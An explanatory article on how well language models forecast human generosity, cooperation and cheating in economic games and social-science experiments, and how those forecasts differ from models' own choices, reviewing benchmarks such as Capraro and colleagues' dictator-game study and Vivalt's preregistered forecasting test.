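# Language models predicting human moral conduct and making moral choices themselves

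## What is the difference between predicting people and choosing for oneself?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A user can ask a model to predict how people behave when they have the chance to cheat, give or help, or can put the model in that situation and ask it to choose. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have collected both kinds of answer, mostly with short experiments that economists designed for human volunteers, and the two may differ. A common hypothesis is that models predict people will be about as selfish as they really are, but choose generously themselves. Testing it requires care about whether the model was asked to predict or to choose.

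In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. In one version, the player finds ten $1 bills in an envelope, keeps as many as she likes and leaves the rest for a stranger. A researcher can put this game to a model in three ways. She can ask for a forecast ("How will 1,000 people divide this?"). She can ask for a simulation ("Answer as a participant"), repeating the request many times and pooling the replies as if they came from a crowd. Or she can ask for the model's own choice ("Divide this"), without giving it a character to play.

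A request to predict what people will do has a factual answer, because someone can run the experiment and count their choices. In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave chatbots the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries, asked how a population of 1,000 people in the relevant country would choose, and compared the replies with what the participants had done. The participants' results are a slightly rough benchmark, because a few hundred students are not 1,000 typical Americans, and a second sample would give a slightly different average.

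A request to divide ten dollars in a dictator game has no correct answer, so a model makes no factual mistake whether it keeps all the money or gives it all away. People can call the choice mean or kind, but only by a standard from outside the game. Some other games do supply a standard. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of behavioural-science tests for AI models, distinguishes mimicking a human subject from acting "on one's own behalf". For the latter, it uses a contest in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Unlike a dictator game, this contest has a winner, so a win rate can measure how well a model plays.

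A prosocial choice benefits others but requires the chooser to give something up. When a language model itself chooses to give away five imaginary dollars, researchers can measure that behaviour, but the sacrifice is only nominal because the model is no poorer afterwards.

Asking a model to simulate a participant resembles both asking it to predict people and asking it to choose for itself. Researchers score the pooled replies against human data, as they would a forecast, but each reply states a choice. It is hard to tell from the replies alone whether the model has reproduced a participant's choice or made the one it would have made anyway.

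What people do also differs from what they approve of. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) explains that the norm in the dictator game is an even split. A player who cares only about money would give nothing. On average, people give an amount between the two. A forecast of 50% or zero would therefore show normative bias, which means predicting what people approve of (an even split) or what theory recommends (giving nothing) instead of what people do.

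### H, F and C

For a given task, H is the human rate, F is the model's forecast of that rate, and C is the model's own choice, all on the same scale. In the dictator game, the scale is the share of the money given away. C is usually an average over many runs because a model's replies vary.

F sometimes takes a little arithmetic. In a sample reply that Capraro and colleagues print, the OpenAI model GPT-4 divided its 1,000 imaginary players of the envelope game into 200 who keep everything, 300 who leave something but less than half, 350 who split evenly, 100 who leave more than half and 50 who leave it all. The researchers spread each range evenly over the 10% steps it covers, so the 300 count as giving 25% on average and the 100 as giving 75%. That makes

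F = (200 × 0 + 300 × 25 + 350 × 50 + 100 × 75 + 50 × 100) / 1,000 = 37.5%.

Three gaps follow from the three letters:

- F − H is the forecast error.
- C − H is the distance of the model's own choice from human conduct.
- C − F is the difference between the model's choice and its forecast.

Only F − H, the forecast minus what people did, is an error in the ordinary sense. It was positive for GPT-4, which forecast average giving of 42.4% across 94 standard dictator games in which people gave 30.6%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same model always split the money evenly when making its own choice. C − H would be 19.4 points, which looks very generous, but C − F would be only 7.6 points. Most of the apparent generosity would match what the model expected of everyone, because C − H always equals (C − F) + (F − H).

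In these terms, the claim that models forecast realistic selfishness but choose generously means that F − H is close to zero and C − F is large and positive. A study that reports only C − H cannot confirm this claim, even if the model chose much more generously than the humans did.

### The games

Most of the evidence comes from half a dozen tasks. Capraro and colleagues chose the dictator game because the recipient is passive, so the amount a dictator gives depends only on her preferences, not on guesses about what the recipient will do.

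In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, who can accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they find unfair. A proposer can therefore make a high offer out of fairness or to avoid rejection.

In the **trust game**, the first player sends some of her money to a second player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to send back. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure trustworthiness.

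In a **public goods game**, each member of a group decides how much of her money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, each dollar in the pot pays 40 cents to every player, so the contributor loses 60 cents while the group as a whole gains 60 cents.

The **prisoner's dilemma** reduces this conflict to two players who can each cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

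In all of these except the dictator game, expectations about the other players can affect the choice. Someone who defects may be selfish or may expect the other player to defect. A model's C is ambiguous in the same way, because it may partly reflect the model's F.

### How a group's reports reveal cheating

The **die-roll task** measures honesty. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced it with students in Zurich. Each participant rolled a die in private, with the experimenters out of the room, and was asked to report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters encouraged participants to keep rolling, ostensibly to check that the die was fair, so the face left showing could not reveal a lie.

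The group's reports can prove that some participants lied, although no single report can. If everyone were honest, each face would make up about one-sixth of the reports, or 16.7%. In Zurich, 35% of the reports were fives, the best-paid number. Honest fives account for 16.7 points of that, so the other 18.3 must come from the 83.3% of participants who rolled something else. This means that 22% of those participants (18.3 / 83.3) falsely reported a five, which is roughly the fifth of participants whom Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe as lying to the fullest extent. About another 20% lied without claiming the maximum.

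A six pays nothing, so people who report one presumably rolled it and told the truth. The share of sixes can therefore be used to estimate how many people are honest. The researchers estimated that 39% were fully honest, which corresponds to sixes in about 6.5% of reports, instead of the 16.7% expected if everyone told the truth.

In *The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) applied this reasoning to die-roll studies in general. If *r* is the share of people who report the worst outcome and *p* is the share who would report it in an honest group, the rate of liars is 1 − *r*/*p*. If 8% report the lowest face when 17% would in an honest group, the rate is 1 − 8/17, or 53%. This is an upper bound, because people who roll the worst number are the most tempted to lie.

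Their other measure is the share of the available extra money that people gain by lying. On a die that pays $1 per point, honest reports average $3.50 and the highest possible claim is $6. The average claim across studies was equivalent to $4.24, so people took (4.24 − 3.50) / (6 − 3.50), or about 30%, of the extra money. A few people telling big lies can produce the same 30% as many people exaggerating slightly, so anyone forecasting "cheating" needs to specify which measure they mean.

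A model cannot physically roll a die, so a researcher who wants C for this task has to supply the roll. She can then see each false report directly, whereas with people she could only infer the total number of false reports.

### How much people give and cheat

| Task | What H measures | Average across studies |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | share of the money given | 28.3% |
| Ultimatum game | share of the money offered | 40% |
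| Die-roll task | people who overstate their roll | 52% |
| Sender–receiver game | senders who mislead another player for gain | 51% |
| Matrix task | people who overstate their score on a number puzzle | 48% |
| Coin-flip task | people with a losing flip who claim a win | 30% |

The dictator figure comes from economist Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of 616 experiments, in which 64% of dictators gave something. The ultimatum figure comes from a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues. The cheating rates come from Gerlach and colleagues, whose full dataset contains 44,050 choices.

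An average gift of 28% does not mean a typical person gives 28%. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full spread of choices, 34.7% of dictators gave nothing, 25.9% gave exactly half and 8.5% gave everything.

Small changes to the game also change H a lot. When dictators could take from the recipient as well as give, average giving in the same collection fell below zero, to about −17%. *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, reports that Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust except for how it coded games with a take option. Wording matters too. In six all-or-nothing games with identical payoffs, the altruistic share ranged from 5% when the instructions used the word "boosting" for the effect on the other player to 29% when they used "stealing".

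The cheating rates need more caution than the giving rates. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, re-examines some of the studies behind them. In one, 60 people flipped a coin four times in private and earned a euro for each tails. By chance, about four of them should have had no tails. None reported this, so the meta-analysis counted 100% of the group as liars, although only about four expected reports were missing. The coin-flip average also includes a single paper 48 times, once for each variation of an experiment in which the prize was a chocolate. Counting that paper once would raise the average from 30% to 35%.

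Gerlach and colleagues accepted some of these points and corrected their data, but the averages hardly changed, at 50% for die-roll tasks and 30% for coin flips. The more damaging objection is that the averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run, which Gerlach and colleagues largely conceded. Individual studies differ a great deal. Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, put the usual share of fully honest people at anywhere from 40% to nearly 70%. A model that forecasts 50% liars for a particular die-roll study may be repeating the literature's average and still be off by 20 points. F should therefore be compared with the H of the experiment whose instructions the model received.

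### Base models and post-trained models

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In the first, they train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights so that the actual next word gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the instructions for a dictator game, it might continue with a participant's decision, another page of instructions or the results section of a paper, since any of these could plausibly come next.

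The second stage, post-training, changes those weights further. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate sample conversations in which an assistant follows instructions. The model then writes several answers to the same request, human raters or an automated reward system judge which are better, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make answers like the better ones more likely. When people make the judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

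Post-training matters for C because it gives the word "you" a fairly stable meaning, which in a prompt to a chatbot is the assistant. "You" has no such fixed referent for a base model, and it is doubtful whether a base model makes choices of its own at all, rather than predicting what some character in a document does next.

It may also affect F. Raters reward answers they approve of, and they may prefer a flattering picture of humanity to an accurate one. Capraro and colleagues suggest human feedback as one possible reason GPT-4 overestimates how much people give, but they add that such chatbots are too opaque to be sure.

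### Scoring a forecast

Studies score forecasts in several ways, and a model can do well on one score and badly on another. Correlation measures whether the forecasts rise and fall with the human figures. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding the same amount to every forecast leaves it unchanged. Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction. Here are two invented forecasts of average giving in four versions of a dictator game:

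| | H | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Version 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Version 3 | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| Version 4 | 40% | 60% | 25% |
| Correlation with H | | 1.0 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | | 20 points | 10 points |

Forecast A ranks the versions perfectly but gets every level wrong. Forecast B has half the error but is useless for telling the versions apart. Which is better depends on what the forecast is for. A would suit a researcher who wants a treatment effect, which is the average difference in an outcome between people who receive an intervention and people who do not, because it gets all such differences right. But a charity that used A to draw up a budget would expect far too much money.

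Neither score measures the spread of choices within a group. Suppose half the people in an experiment give nothing and half give 50%, and a model forecasts 25% for everyone. The forecast matches the average exactly but is wrong for every person. The Wasserstein distance measures this error as the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. Here every person has to move by 25 points, so the distance is 25.

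Current models do make this kind of mistake. Huang and colleagues compared the spread of models' answers, measured by standard deviation, with the spread of people's on nine measures from economic games and personality surveys. Averaged over the nine measures, the leading general-purpose models had only 0.53 to 0.70 of the human spread. Of the models compared, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest to the human averages but had the narrowest spread, at 0.53. Centaur-70B, which its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments, reached 0.93 but was further from the human averages. Two samples of people never match exactly, so Huang and colleagues resampled their human data to estimate the smallest distance from the human distribution that a model could be expected to reach. The best model on each task was, on average, 4.6 times that far away.

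## How well do language models predict the results of social-science experiments?

A health agency with ten draft messages about vaccination mainly wants to know which one would persuade the most people. A model could misjudge how many people get vaccinated and still rank the messages correctly. Most research on how well models forecast experiments is about treatment effects of this kind, and the results are better than the narrow spread of simulated answers might suggest.

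*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026) draws on a collection of 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All the experiments used nationally representative samples and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to hide a disappointing result, so the collection should include failed interventions as well as successful ones.

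### From simulated answers to a predicted effect

To predict an experiment's results, Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, along with the message and survey questions from one condition, and asked how those people would respond. They repeated this for the other conditions. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers in two conditions.

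Suppose an experiment tests whether a story about a hungry family makes people more willing to support a food bank, with willingness rated from 0 to 100. The simulated participants average 52 without the story and 60 with it, so the predicted effect is 8 points. The real participants average 61 and 65, so the real effect is 4 points. The predicted effect is in the right direction but twice as large as the real one, and both simulated averages are too low.

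GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also did well. The usually quoted correlation, 0.85, comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used a slightly different collection, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. In that paper, GPT-4 equalled or surpassed the human forecasters.

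Language models became able to predict experimental results within one generation. In *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), models and 119 experts forecast the findings of a single large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts correlated with the results at 0.87, GPT-4's at 0.89, and those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, at 0.07.

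GPT-4 predicted the order of the effects much more accurately than their sizes. In a commentary on the Nature paper, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts its predicted effects at around twice the real ones. The correlation between predicted and real effects doesn't show this exaggeration, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. But the number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who relied on a forecast twice the real effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required. Halving every forecast would correct for this, provided the exaggeration is about the same in the next experiment.

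Correlations were lower in a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies. A megastudy tests many interventions at once against the same outcome. Experts' pooled predictions were no better than the model's, which suggests that the task is harder rather than that the model has a particular weakness. Part of the difficulty may be that interventions designed for one purpose tend to have effects of similar size, which are harder to tell apart than the large and tiny effects in a collection of 70 unrelated experiments.

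Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ. Accuracy was broadly similar across demographic groups, though some differences favoured white and Republican samples. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested a harmful use of this ability. A model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages may still help someone pick the most damaging ones from an existing set.

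### From survey answers to behaviour

Survey experiments mostly measure what people say. A model that predicts whether participants say they are willing to help a food bank may be poor at predicting whether they will give to one. Field experiments avoid this problem by recording what people do in ordinary life, such as whether an employer replies to an application or a family enrols in health insurance.

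*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. Anthropic's Claude extracted 1,261 conclusions from them and wrote two false alternatives to each. For example, if an experiment had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI model then read a description of the experiment and chose among the three conclusions.

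GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when it reasoned in writing before answering (chain-of-thought) and 75% when it did not. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 68% and 61%. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but a fairer baseline is nearly 50%, because journals mostly publish experiments that found a relationship and a guesser could expect to reach that score by never choosing "no relationship".

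A model could also score 100% on the task without predicting the size of any effect, because Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from conclusions that had them. For example, "increases income by 30%" became "increases income".

When asked the same question 20 times, the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Pooling repeated answers removes random mistakes but not consistent ones, and a user who saw the same answer 20 times would have no warning that it was wrong.

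#### Are moral topics harder?

Chen and colleagues attribute some of the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This would matter a great deal for a report on moral conduct, but their evidence is thin. They had Claude label each conclusion's topics and its tone as positive or negative, then tested whether the labels predicted accuracy. No topic made a significant difference by itself, only in combination with tone.

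Without written reasoning, GPT-4o was more accurate on positive conclusions about ethnicity. The coefficient for ethical dilemmas had the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model avoiding negative conclusions about ethical dilemmas, but if the coefficient is read the same way as the one for ethnicity, the model was less accurate on positive conclusions. Neither result was significant when GPT-4o reasoned in writing, and the labels then explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. The social-norms result was significant only for GPT-3.5.

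There is better evidence from psychology that models do worse on sensitive subjects. In 2025, Cui and colleagues reran 156 psychology and management experiments with models in place of people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss the project in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a critique of simulated participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but the replication rate dropped from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

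Worse, the same project found that the models produced a significant result for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human samples, depending on the model. A simulation that finds effects nearly everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones, so a high replication rate is little evidence of accuracy unless one also knows how often the simulation finds effects that are not there.

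### Memorised results

A model's training data may cover much of the internet and include the paper whose results the model is supposed to predict. Recalling those results would not help anyone planning a new experiment. The usual safeguard is to test the model on results that became public only after its training cut-off, the date when the developer stopped adding text to the training data. The model cannot have memorised those results.

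Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on studies that had not been published or posted by its training cut-off. In the 2024 version of their paper, the correlation for these studies was 0.90, slightly above the overall figure, which is good evidence that recall does not explain the result. Such checks were rare at the time. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, in which only the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues had made the comparison on new scenarios.

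In a similar test, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, which had a training cut-off of October 2023, was more accurate on papers published in 2024 than on those from any other year. But economics papers often circulate as working papers for years before a journal publishes them, so many of the "new" results could have been online well before the cut-off.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, shows how easily experimental results become public early. She searched for the first public trace of each experiment's findings and excluded any paper with an earlier disclosure. Some results had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or an earlier report on the programme, and one author had described a finding to the media without naming the experiment. Models sometimes reported recalling results from the excluded papers, but never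 from the ones she kept.

Familiar scenarios can also inflate a model's accuracy, even if no results leaked into its training data. A model that has seen a well-known vignette many times may match people's answers to it but do worse on an unfamiliar one. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, made small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched human ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied by model. The models were rating how moral an act is, not predicting who would commit it, but familiarity may also inflate their accuracy on the classic economic games, which are at least as famous as the vignettes.

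A model can legitimately draw on earlier studies to predict the results of a new experiment, just as an expert forecasting a new tutoring experiment draws on old ones. Hullman and colleagues explain that the problem arises when a researcher measures a model's accuracy on scenarios that were in its training data and assumes it will be equally accurate on scenarios that were not.

### Forecasts made before the results were public

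Vivalt's study is the strictest test of recent models. She started from the plans that economists file in public registries before running an experiment. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into specific questions without seeing the papers that followed, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. One question was how much a set of pricing offers would change the probability that a visitor to a shop buys something. The forecasting models received the plans and the questions, had no internet access, and predicted the effects directly, without simulating participants.

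The plans yielded 14,103 questions, but most had no clear match in the finished papers. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained, all with results first released in 2026. Each model forecast only results released after its cut-off. GPT-6 Astra's cut-off was the end of April 2026, which left 862 questions from 21 papers.

Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations, which makes them comparable across outcomes as different as test scores and shop purchases. An effect of 0.1 means the intervention moved the average by a tenth of the typical spread among people. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. If half of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this would be an error of about 2.7 points.

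How impressive that is depends on the size of the effects. If most interventions do very little, always predicting "no effect" will seldom be far wrong. Vivalt therefore compared the model with simple rules. One predicts the average effect found in all the other papers. Another predicts each study's result from all the other studies of the same intervention and outcome, but she could apply it only to an older collection of development programmes.

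| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Other studies of the same intervention (older collection) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Mean squared error gives most weight to large misses because it squares each miss before averaging. Always predicting zero scores 0.040 on this measure. GPT-6 Astra's error is about 47% lower, a substantial improvement over an easy baseline. The comparison with the older collection overstates the difference because the programmes in that collection had larger effects. When Vivalt rescales those effects to match, the older collection's error falls to 0.035 and the difference from GPT-6 Astra is no longer statistically significant.

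Some of the model's remaining error comes from random noise in the experiments' measurements. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would differ from the measured effect. On the 538 questions for which Vivalt could estimate this noise, removing it reduces the mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, was clearly overconfident, at 65%. Wider ranges tended to come with larger errors, so a user can tell in advance which forecasts to trust less. This is an advantage over Chen and colleagues' method, in which a model could be wrong 20 times out of 20.

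The forecasts in Vivalt's study were closer to the right scale than GPT-4's had been. For the three newest models, the lines of best fit between forecasts and results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, where 1 would mean that the forecasts were on the right scale. It is hard to tell whether this is because the models were newer or because Vivalt asked them for effects directly, whereas Ashokkumar and colleagues had calculated effects from simulated answers.

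Some plans contained findings from a pilot, a small trial run before the main experiment, which may have made the results easier to predict. The plan for a study of nursing-home admissions, for example, included racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Excluding the papers with pilot findings removes only three of GPT-6 Astra's 21 papers but 611 of its 862 questions. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.023 against 0.038 for the average of the other papers. The advantage also remains after removing the papers that each model forecast best, in case some of their results had leaked.

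Vivalt's experiments deal with real conduct far more than the survey collection does, including school phone bans, job search, tutoring and taking HIV medication. But few are about moral conduct. Tests of discrimination, such as the nursing-home study, are among the closest. The experiments also have detailed plans, and models generally forecast better when the plan was longer. A one-paragraph description of a new honesty experiment may give a model much less information.

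### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

A researcher who has not yet run an experiment cannot check a predicted effect, but she can check whether simulated participants answer like real ones before any intervention. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether a good match on those answers is a reason to trust the simulated effects.

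The data came from a climate experiment in which 59,508 participants in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions or none. For each participant, three models received the text of any intervention and a profile with details such as age, education and politics. The models then predicted the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and performance on a voluntary task. The task offered a small prosocial choice, in which people could work to have up to eight trees planted.

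The models' predictions for individuals were about as accurate as those of ordinary regressions fitted to the human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But the models missed the treatment effects by about 9 points, compared with slightly over 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting individuals and errors in predicting treatment effects was only 0.10, so how well the models predicted individuals in a country was almost no help in judging how well they predicted the effects there.

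Trying to make the simulation more realistic could make its predicted treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji gave the models the real answers of six similar people as examples. This reduced the errors for individuals in all three models, but increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A researcher with data only from an untreated group would have seen the predictions for individuals improve without detecting the larger errors in treatment effects.

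The tree-planting task was the hardest outcome to predict, partly, it seems, because the models tied actions too closely to opinions. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with the work human participants did, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulated data. When Li and Ji rewrote an intervention to argue the opposite case, the predicted effects on attitudes generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action did not change in a consistent direction.

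Telling the model that attitudes and actions are only loosely related did not reliably help. Having it reason step by step from a person's values to her behaviour reduced the errors in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations, even though the simulated link between belief and action, already too strong, became less realistic still, with a correlation of 0.75.

These were small models even when they were new (the others were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and all the interventions were about climate change, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current models or other topics. But any model's forecasts can be right on average and still be wrong about the difference between groups. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with donations and political affiliation. If a model's forecasts of people's donations are $1 too high for one party's supporters and $1 too low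 for the other's, and the parties are equally large, the average error is zero. But the forecast difference between the parties is wrong by $2, so if the real difference is $1.50, the model may even forecast that the less generous party gives more.

More simulated participants would not fix this, because they would all share the same error, but researchers can use a sample of real people to correct it. If a model predicts an average gift of 45% for 200 participants who gave 30% on average, a researcher can subtract 15 points from its predictions for 10,000 more people like them. When a study is meant to establish a fact about people, Hullman and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, which also account for uncertainty in the correction. They see uncorrected simulations as useful for exploring ideas and designs. Another approach is to train the model on human answers. In *Finetuning LLMs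 for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this with 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments.

### Why an effect is not a level

The reason a model can be good at effects and bad at levels, or the reverse, is a matter of subtraction. In any experiment with two conditions,

predicted effect = real effect + (error with the treatment − error without it).

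If a model's forecasts for the two conditions are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel when the effect is calculated. Suppose that half of the people in an experiment cheat, and that signing an honesty pledge reduces this to 40%. A model that forecasts 80% without the pledge and 70% with it correctly predicts the 10-point effect, although it greatly overestimates how many people cheat. A second model that forecasts 48% and 43% is within 3 points of both cheating rates, but predicts only half the effect.

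A model's errors often partly cancel when two conditions are compared. A model that overestimates how well people behave probably does so in both conditions. Similarly, people who sign up for online studies differ from the general population in many of their opinions, yet experiments on them often find much the same treatment effects. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this analogy in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* to argue that biased simulations can still be informative. They report that simulated groups matched the direction of human effects in five of six comparisons, though these involved hypothetical foreign-policy decisions, not moral conduct.

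Errors do not always cancel out. If a model predicts that only 5% of people will cheat without an intervention, it cannot predict that the intervention will reduce cheating by 10 percentage points.

Simulated people look less accurate when studies directly check the levels of their answers. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, an analysis for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) finds that simulated survey respondents replicate American opinion poorly. They exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look almost universal. The evidence on simulating individuals is mixed. Hullman and colleagues cite a project in which models were given long interviews with 1,000 people. The resulting simulations matched those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But in *AI agents not ready to replace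 humans in behavioral research*, Gupta (2026) reports on a newer study in which such "digital twins" did not replicate the views of the people they simulated.

GPT-4 predicted treatment effects about as well as pooled human forecasters, but it overestimated average giving in standard dictator games by nearly 12 percentage points. The second result is the relevant one for the claim that models forecast realistic selfishness, because F − H compares levels rather than treatment effects. A model's predicted treatment effects can correlate highly with the real ones almost regardless of how selfish it predicts people to be.

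## How accurately do models predict how much people give and cooperate?

GPT-4 overestimated giving in standard dictator games by 12 points, mostly because it predicted that too many people would give everything away, not because it predicted slightly larger gifts from everyone.

The 12-point figure is from the 2024 preprint by Capraro and colleagues. The published version, *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025), keeps 106 of these sets of dictator-game instructions, from 12 countries, and adds the newer GPT-4o. None of the four chatbots the researchers tested met the benchmark. GPT-4 and GPT-4o underestimated self-interest and overestimated altruism, which the researchers call an "optimistic bias". The other two, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, often misunderstood the request or kept making the same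 mistakes.

### Too many people who give everything

For each experiment, GPT-4 estimated, with a margin of error, how many of 1,000 imaginary people would make each choice. The researchers converted its replies into the shares of people giving 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.

In 11 of the preprint's 108 cases, the reply did not fit those 10% steps. For example, dictators in a Finnish experiment had 16 euros, and GPT-4 forecast that 400 of 1,000 people would give between 1 and 4 euros. When asked to redo the forecast in 10% steps, it repeatedly produced numbers that did not add up to 1,000, so the researchers spread the 400 people over the steps themselves. Leaving out such cases did not change the overall results.

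For 41 of the standard games, they could compare the whole forecast distribution with what people did:

| Share of the money given | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Exactly half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Any other amount | 30.9% | 40.4% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted that giving would peak at nothing, half and everything. That is a success, since a forecaster who knew only the average might have put most people near 30%. But GPT-4 overestimated how many people give everything, which raised its forecast average by 13.1 points, and underestimated how many split evenly, which lowered the average by only 5.1 points.

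In the two replies that the preprint prints in full, GPT-4 forecast that 5% of people would give everything. That is below the human rate, so some of its other forecasts must have been far above 21.6%. Its errors in forecasting average giving varied just as much. GPT-4 overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 standard games, and in one Spanish experiment it forecast 52.5% when people gave 12.0%. In another experiment, it forecast 17.5% when people gave 59.6%.

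None of the factors the researchers checked explained which forecasts were inaccurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly with the length of the instructions, the number of citations, the country or whether the participants were students. GPT-4 also did no better on papers that were online before 2021, when its training data ended, so any results it had memorised did little to improve its forecasts.

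#### Letting dictators take money

In eight of the experiments, dictators could take some of the recipient's money as well as give away their own. People give less often in this version, and even splits tend to be less common. GPT-4 predicted both changes. Its forecast of the share of people who give anything fell from 77.4% to 55.5%, and its forecast of even splits fell by almost two-thirds.

GPT-4 still greatly underestimated how much people take. Average giving was −16.7%, meaning people took more than they gave, but GPT-4 forecast +17.6%. Giving was 47 percentage points lower than in the standard games, and GPT-4 predicted a drop of only 25. It therefore predicted only about half of the change, whereas it had exaggerated the treatment effects in the survey experiments.

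Those averages compare different sets of experiments, but some studies ran versions both with and without the option to take. In a Danish study, real giving fell by 50 points when taking was possible, while the forecast fell by 26. In a Turkish study, real giving fell by 47 points and the forecast by less than 3.

#### "Boost" and "steal"

For the six all-or-nothing games that differed only in a verb, the researchers asked GPT-4 for each forecast eight times and averaged the answers.

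| Verb | Altruistic choices, people | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| Take | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Demand | 14.5% | 37.5% |
| Donate | 11.5% | 33.8% |
| Give | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| Boost | 5.0% | 36.9% |

GPT-4 correctly forecast the most altruism for "steal" and ranked the other verbs correctly except for "boost". Its forecasts correlate with the actual rates at 0.91, but at 0.49 without "steal". Every forecast is much too high, by 25 points on average. The forecasts could have helped a researcher choose the most effective wording, but they overestimated how many people would behave altruistically by a factor of nearly three.

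GPT-4 overestimated people's generosity in all three kinds of game, and its error was larger in the two less familiar kinds (34 and 25 points) than in the standard one. F − H is therefore not close to zero for this model.

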